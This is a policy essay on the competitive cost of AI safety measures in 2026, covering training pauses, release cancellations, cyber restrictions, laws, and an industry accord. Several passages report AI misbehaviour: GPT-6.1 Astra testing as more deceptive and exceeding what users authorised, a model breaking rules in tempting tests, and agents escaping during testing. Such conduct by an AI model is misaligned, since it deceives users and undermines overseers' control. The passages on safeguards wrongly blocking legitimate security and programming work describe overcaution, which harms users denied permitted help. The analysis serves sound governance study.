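We also can't tell from the revenue figures what would happen to a leading developer that stopped alone, which is the case that matters most for the claim about training cost. The two companies interrupted reinforcement learning in the same summer. If each lost two weeks, neither fell behind the other, but both fell two weeks behind any rival that kept working. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic thought its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too.

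### The delay to Anthropic's next base model

Anthropic's longest delay will continue into 2027. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the aim was to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Model weights are the trained parameters, and anyone who stole them could run the model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) adds that he may postpone the start again if the safety and security work isn't good enough by January.

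Besides delaying its next model, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security projects, many of them from the teams that make its models more capable and run them for customers. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens had already moved. The moves will probably slow some work on capabilities even after pretraining starts.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Two such delays would cut a typical lead to three weeks. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that the delay applies only to pretraining, so Anthropic can still improve its existing models in the meantime.

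Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month to protect it from theft. This may be the same delay that Amodei later announced. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. A company selling shares has legal reasons to list every risk, so the warning is weak evidence of how much Anthropic expects to lose. Any lost sales would come later in 2027, when customers could otherwise have bought the new model.

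### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. It was also better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve "a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She said it is difficult to keep a model within its permitted limits while letting it work through obstacles.

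Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its best-aligned model by its own tests. In a test designed to tempt it into breaking the rules, Astra never tried to, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried 56% of the time. Some of that progress did not carry over to the next version. Alignment work at OpenAI therefore looks like an expense that recurs with each model, as Leike feared, and that can rise without warning.

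After the cancellation, OpenAI's customers kept GPT-6 Astra but missed the planned improvement. OpenAI continued to work on the underlying model. It released a better flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, two to seven weeks after the planned October release. By then Anthropic had been selling its new top model, Claude Fable 5.2, for eight days, and Google had released two new Gemini 4 models. Some customers may have tried these rivals first, but the delay was short.

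OpenAI also released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 29 September, the day after it announced the cancellation. It described the model as close to Astra in coding, computer use and professional work, at a fifth of the price. On OpenRouter, most work went to adequate models that cost less than the best ones, so many customers probably cared more about GPT-6.1 Sol than about the cancelled release. A developer that sells several models loses less by withholding its most capable one than a developer with only one product would.

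This case is fairly encouraging for a developer that accepts a temporary shortfall in capability. But OpenAI has not published sales figures for the separate models, and two to seven weeks is too short to show how many customers would leave if the weakness lasted.

### Refusing requests in one field

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but restricted its use for cybersecurity. The company had concluded that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, an ability it classes as "Critical" under its safety rules. The public version therefore refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI first opened that work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

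In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

The restrictions also affect people with harmless requests. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. They can interrupt legitimate security work, and sometimes long tasks or work not directly related to security. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, may be able to review the interrupted action and continue, but the task stops for customers who connect their own software to the model. Programming was the largest category of use on OpenRouter, so frequently interrupting harmless programming work could drive away valuable customers, even if few of them want help with cyberattacks.

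Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which has the full set of safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Organisations must pass a verification programme to buy Mythos 5.2 directly, but business customers can use it through a security product.

Both versions cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra, which also has extra cybersecurity filters, costs the same. Anthropic therefore didn't need to discount the restricted version to sell it, which suggests that most buyers put little value on the missing abilities, though Anthropic may also keep the prices equal for simplicity.

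Wrongly blocked requests seem to matter more. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic made this improvement while cutting the price by a fifth and raising the model's scores, so this kind of shortfall can shrink as the developer refines its filters. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE, a programming test, against 62.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

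Enforcing restrictions can also cost money. The Indian Express reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers that Anthropic later found had broken its usage policies or commercial terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of these customers may have broken rules unrelated to dangerous requests, so the figure is an upper limit on the cost of stricter safety enforcement alone. Even so, it is several times the $0.5 billion overhead on one training run in the earlier example.

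A leading developer seems able to accept weaker capability in a single field as long as its model remains strong elsewhere. It also keeps the full model for its own research and can offer it to trusted customers, including governments and defenders. If the developer removed the ability during training, it and those customers would have only the weaker version too.

The risk of losing customers is greater for a developer whose customers mostly work in the restricted field. A small security company that can't pass verification might choose a rival's model or an open-weight one, even if that model is generally less capable. If another developer offered the same abilities without restrictions, the restricting developer would lose more of the customers who need them.

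### Rules about when to pause

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 was in some ways stricter than its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the dangers of increasingly capable models. Many people had understood earlier versions as a promise to stop development if the company's safeguards fell behind, although Anthropic had always kept the right to change its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Under version 3.0, introduced in February 2026, Anthropic need not pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

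Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on public disclosure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a public list of safety goals and a commitment to publish a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic says that missing the goals would reflect poorly on it, but that they are "no hard commitments".

The new rule resembles Hubinger's test of training competitiveness, because in both a lead lets a developer take on safety measures. Anthropic's "significant" lead is as vague as Hubinger's "reasonable" one. But Hubinger uses the lead to judge whether a method is practical, while Anthropic uses it to decide whether the company has to pause. Under Anthropic's rule, the developer with the smallest lead has the weakest duty to pause, even if its model is just as dangerous.

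A pause can also end the duty to pause by shrinking the developer's lead. Under the rule, a developer that is 15 weeks ahead and treats any lead under 10 weeks as insignificant would have to pause for only five weeks if its rivals kept working at the same pace. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's scores would also make it hard to check whether the developer had measured its lead correctly.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own set of safety rules, required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, after tests could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The requirement depended on what the model could do, regardless of OpenAI's lead. Such a rule protects the public better when the leading developers are close together, but it also puts a developer at a greater disadvantage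 if its rivals don't follow it.

Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own, except by admitting outside evaluators. A month later, Anthropic announced the delay to its next pretraining run. This partly contradicts his reading, since the company delayed an important step without waiting for its rivals to agree to anything. But a delay of several weeks, during which other development continues, is much smaller than an open-ended pause.

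Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model because of safety and security concerns, and he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He had an interest in showing that companies can manage such decisions themselves. Meta funds its AI laboratory from its other businesses, so delaying a model is less risky for Meta than for Anthropic, which earned about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from customers who pay by how much they use Claude.

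## Laws and agreements that put the same costs on rivals

Anthropic's policy doesn't require the company to pause when its lead is small, partly because its rivals might not stop. A law that bound every developer would weaken that reason. If all of them had to pay for the same safety work, the extra training cost would not put a careful developer at a disadvantage. How far this is true depends on what the law requires and which developers it covers.

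Suppose two developers each have a model that scores 70, and one of them is choosing between two safety methods. The first method adds $0.5 billion to training costs without changing the score. The second costs nothing but lowers the score to 64.

| Rule | Developer uses the expensive method | Developer uses the weakening method |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pays $0.5 billion more than its rival | 6 points behind |
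| Everyone must do the expensive safety work | Pays the same as its rival | 6 points behind, and pays the $0.5 billion too |
| Nobody may sell a model that fails a safety test | The rival must also make its model safe or leave the market | Behind only rivals that pass the test with a stronger model |
| Everyone pauses for the same time | Can do slow safety work without losing its lead | 6 points behind, but the gap doesn't grow |
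| Voluntary pledge to do the expensive safety work | Pays more than any rival that breaks the pledge | 6 points behind |

### Duties on how developers build and test models

The law on frontier models in December 2026 mostly requires developers to test, document and report. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal questions three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

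| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties on large developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission has had enforcement powers since August | Have outside experts test very capable models, monitor models after release, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours, regularly summarise the risks of internal use |
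| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start in 2028 | Publish a safety framework, pay an independent auditor to check compliance every year |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, because developers of frontier models operate nationwide.

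The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for example, requires a large developer to describe how it decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. But the developer chooses the thresholds and the precautions. One company could triple its training costs to make a model safer while another ran a few tests, and both could comply. The Act therefore gives developers similar paperwork and reporting costs without making them pay for the same training method.

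New York's attorney general can also fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. A company that promises to monitor all its reinforcement learning is therefore more exposed to fines than one that promises little. This gives a careful developer a small reason to write a vaguer framework, although publishing the frameworks may have the opposite effect, because customers and journalists can compare the promises.

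The fines are too small to affect a decision about an expensive training method. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and Illinois has the same limits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). A developer would have to commit about 168 violations before the maximum fines matched a $0.5 billion training overhead. A developer that failed to file its disclosure statement in New York would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the regulator's costs, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

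European fines are large enough to matter. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). At Anthropic's third-quarter sales rate of $68 billion a year, 3% is about $2 billion, or four times that overhead.

Congress may add a federal law, the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in the House in July and would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would reportedly also add audits and disclosures for AI systems that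 help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trahan's Republican co-author hasn't signed on to the changes.

### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimate in the American debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, which calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which CCIA expects because companies would adopt AI faster. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with frontier models, so it doesn't measure what frontier developers would pay.

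Suppose a large developer employs 100 people on compliance at $500,000 each, or $50 million a year. New York also charges large developers for the cost of administering its law. If that cost were $50 million a year and five developers split it equally, each would pay another $10 million. The total of $60 million is 6% of the cost of a $1 billion training run and 12% of the $0.5 billion overhead in the earlier examples. These inputs are guesses, but the true total would have to be more than eight times as large to match that overhead.

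The true extra cost is probably even lower for the leading developers. According to the legislature's findings in the RAISE Act, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. They would have employed many of the same people without the law.

The same $60 million would take about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue but 12% of the revenue of a company that had just passed $500 million. Compliance is mostly a fixed cost, so it favours whichever developer sells most. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued that inconsistent state laws cost smaller businesses most and might drive some services out of certain states, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). His examples were online-safety rules such as age checks. The laws on frontier models avoid much of this problem by exempting smaller companies from their heaviest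 duties.

### Who escapes

Exemptions for smaller companies keep regulation from fully equalizing costs. In New York, a developer counts as large only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers of frontier models still have to publish a basic report on each model and disclose serious incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so.

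Revenue is an odd test for this purpose. A developer's total includes the revenue of its affiliates, which are companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same owner, so Google's sales count towards Google DeepMind's total and Meta's towards its AI laboratory's. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a start-up could raise $10 billion, train a frontier model and sell almost nothing, and the law would treat it as small. Subsidized developers can best afford extra training cost, yet some of them would have the lightest duties.

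Developers that train models efficiently can avoid coverage by staying below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek-V3 used about a hundredth of the computation of GPT-4.5, so it would have been covered only if GPT-4.5 had used about 100 times the threshold. New York counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, which makes the threshold harder to avoid by moving computation to later stages.

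National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the law can cover companies headquartered abroad, because it applies to any frontier model that someone develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York. But a fine would be much harder to collect from a company with no American staff or assets.

The RAISE Act has no exemption for open-weight models either, since its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. But its duties fall on whoever trained the model, so an American company that downloads a Chinese model and sells access to it on OpenRouter can usually keep doing so even if the Chinese developer publishes no safety framework.

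Chinese models handle about half of OpenRouter's tokens, so this gap covers a large part of the market. The gap does little harm to American developers while compliance costs them 0.1% of revenue. If a legislature required a training method that raised costs by 50% for every developer under its jurisdiction, rivals elsewhere would gain a much larger advantage.

### Rules about which models can be sold

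A market-access rule helps a developer with a weaker model by removing stronger competitors that fail a safety test. In the earlier pricing example, a developer whose model was 3 points behind its rival's earned 12 units of profit. If a regulator banned the rival's model and the next-best model was 6 points below the developer's, the developer would earn 294 units. No training subsidy in that example would be worth as much.

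A strict safety test protects a developer with a weaker model only as long as no richer rival can make a stronger model safe enough to pass. The test also gives richer rivals a strong reason to find a way to do so.

The EU has a rule of this kind that it could use. In September, in answer to a question about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could assess models, demand safety improvements and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents. By the time Regnier spoke, Anthropic had disclosed break-ins similar to those by OpenAI's agents.

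The Commission has moved slowly since then. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that she had sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents had happened in Europe. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The AI Act exempts some research activities, which might cover these incidents because the models escaped during testing, but Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could still treat them as failures of risk assessment.

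A narrower EU ban shows how a rule on market access can offset a capability shortfall in one field. Since 2 December, it has been illegal in the EU to sell or use AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). An image generator that refuses these requests no longer competes for European customers with legal rivals that accept them. DALL·E 2 had no such protection when it launched with stricter limits than its rivals.

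These rules apply only in the jurisdictions that adopt them. A developer that weakened its model to sell it in Europe would still be behind its rivals in Asia and America unless it kept a stronger version for those markets. A recall also cannot remove an open-weight model from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. In a military contest, an opponent has no reason to obey the rules.

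### Limits on pace

If every developer stops for four weeks, a leader that was 15 weeks ahead is still 15 weeks ahead when they resume. It can use the time for inspections that more chips can't speed up. An agreed pause therefore mostly removes the concern that delays add up, a problem that more spending can't fix.

A shared pause preserves the leading developer's lead, but a shared ceiling on capability removes it. If developers agreed not to build any model scoring above 180, a leader that reached 180 would have to stop, and a rival 15 weeks behind would catch up 15 weeks later. A developer that wants to use its lead to work on safety should therefore prefer the pause, though it might still accept a ceiling if it thought that systems above that score were too dangerous for anyone to build.

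Even a shared pause may not fully preserve a lead. A follower can use the time to study the leader's published work, and research that needs few chips can continue. Developers outside the agreement also keep working.

None of the American laws or European duties described here limits how fast companies can improve their models. The nearest American measure, an executive order from June 2026, asks developers to give the government early access to advanced models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the signed order asks for a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites a consultant who attributes the change to industry pressure.

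If developers held back release for the whole period, the difference would be large:

| | Share of a 15-week lead, if one developer waits alone | Share of a 7-month lead over Chinese developers | Share of a 4-month lead over Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 29% | 14% | 25% |
| 90 days | 86% | 42% | 74% |

The average American lead is seven months and the smallest is four. If all American developers waited, the loss in the first column would disappear, but Chinese developers would still gain that time on them. The table probably overstates the harm, because a developer could run its own final tests while the government had access, and its researchers could keep using the model.

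These figures give some support to President Trump's objection to rules that slow American companies. On the day he put off signing the earlier version of the order, he said he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" over China (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). A 90-day wait could use up most of America's lead when the gap is smallest. The objection is much weaker against a 30-day wait, which could not use up that much of the lead.

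Trump's officials have opposed rules that would cause far less delay. In February the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Publishing a plan takes a developer almost no time, so fear of losing the lead to China is a poor reason to reject that bill. Zuckerberg's objection that the industry has no need to slow down is different, because it depends on companies handling the risks themselves.

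The government has also tried to preserve the lead by slowing Chinese developers. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop them renting restricted chips in data centres outside China, and members of Congress circulated a bill that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. But the department had earlier approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report. That is more than half Epoch AI's median estimate of Google DeepMind's chip count, though the types differ. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since stopped shipping the model that most concerned lawmakers.

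Chip controls make either disadvantage easier for a leading American developer to bear. They raise training costs for Chinese rivals and give the developer more time before those rivals can match a model that safety work has weakened. They don't affect competition between American companies, which are often only weeks ahead of one another.

### Pledges

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, and the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for the whole system. The accord creates no legal duty, though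 Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

In early December, the signatories agreed on deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they are to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim for a board committee to have met by the January deadline. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

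Most of the leading American developers have signed the accord, so it could make their costs more equal if they all keep it. The promised audits resemble those in Illinois and would begin about a year earlier. But none of the four layers requires a safer training method or a minimum amount of spending. A company could satisfy the accord with cheap controls, and one that spent heavily would have no assurance that the others were doing the same.

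A company that quietly stopped complying wouldn't face a fine either. Customers might punish it, but only if they learned what the auditor had found. Chinese developers haven't signed the accord, so it can only add to American companies' costs when they compete with them. The government's early access to new models has the same problem. The review is voluntary and confidential, so a developer that delays a model for it can't easily check whether its rivals have done so too. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the review's rules.

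### Why the size of the cost still matters

Christiano's two responses to the alignment tax were to get developers to pay it and to reduce it. Laws and accords belong to the first approach. The second involves making existing kinds of AI easier to align, or speeding up research on kinds that are already easier to align. A well-enforced law might seem to make the second approach unnecessary, since every developer would have to pay the tax, however large it was.

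An alignment researcher argued in a forum post that the size of the alignment tax matters even if it is compulsory, as with ordinary taxes. More people will pay a compulsory tax of 0.1% than one of 80%, because people evade a tax only when it is high enough to justify hiring lawyers, risking a fine or moving abroad. AI research is also easier to hide than many other activities, because ordinary graphics chips are spread all over the world.

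A reader replied that governments mainly need rules they can verify are being followed. An expensive safety measure that is easy to inspect could be more useful to them than a cheap one that nobody outside the company can see. The researcher accepted that measures should be easy to audit and added this to the post, but still thought that low cost would improve compliance. The reader agreed that heavy enforcement drives people to evade it.

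A calculation reconciles most of this disagreement. Let T be the cost of obeying a rule, p the chance that a regulator catches a developer that breaks it, F the penalty, and E the other costs of evasion. A developer that cares only about money will obey if T < pF + E. Ignoring E, if obeying costs $0.5 billion and the fine is $2 billion, the developer will obey only if the chance of detection is above 25%. If research cut the cost of obeying to $0.1 billion, any chance above 5% would be enough. Halving the cost of a safety method therefore helps as much as doubling the chance of detection.

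The size of the penalty matters equally. New York's $3 million limit is too low to make a developer pay a $0.5 billion overhead, even if a single violation were certain to be detected. Exclusion from a large market is a much stronger deterrent. If a fifth of Anthropic's sales were in the EU, a year's exclusion would cost it about $13.6 billion in sales. Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of sales in the first half of 2026, so at that rate it would lose about $9 billion, and a 6% chance of exclusion would be enough to justify the overhead.

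Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* cautions that a company might not choose its safety measures by comparing their benefits with their cost. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused training in 2026 though no fine forced them to, and another company might refuse a cheap measure because its managers think the risk is imaginary.

The calculation also fails for a method that caps capability, because T is then the value of everything the safe system can't do. In a struggle between states, that value could exceed any fine, so a government that wanted the unsafe system for itself would probably not enforce the rule. A regulator can at least put a price on extra training cost and set a penalty against it.

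But auditing a training method is harder than testing a finished model. An outside tester needs only access to the model to see whether it refuses a dangerous request, while an auditor needs records, computer logs and interviews with staff to check how the developer trained it. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR's assessment took eleven weeks. Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

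Illinois's annual audits should therefore make a real difference to enforcement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a move from companies' own reports to independent verification. An auditor with access to training records could check whether a developer carried out the inspections it promised, which no test of the finished model would reveal. But the audits don't start until 2028, and they cover only what the developer has committed to do.
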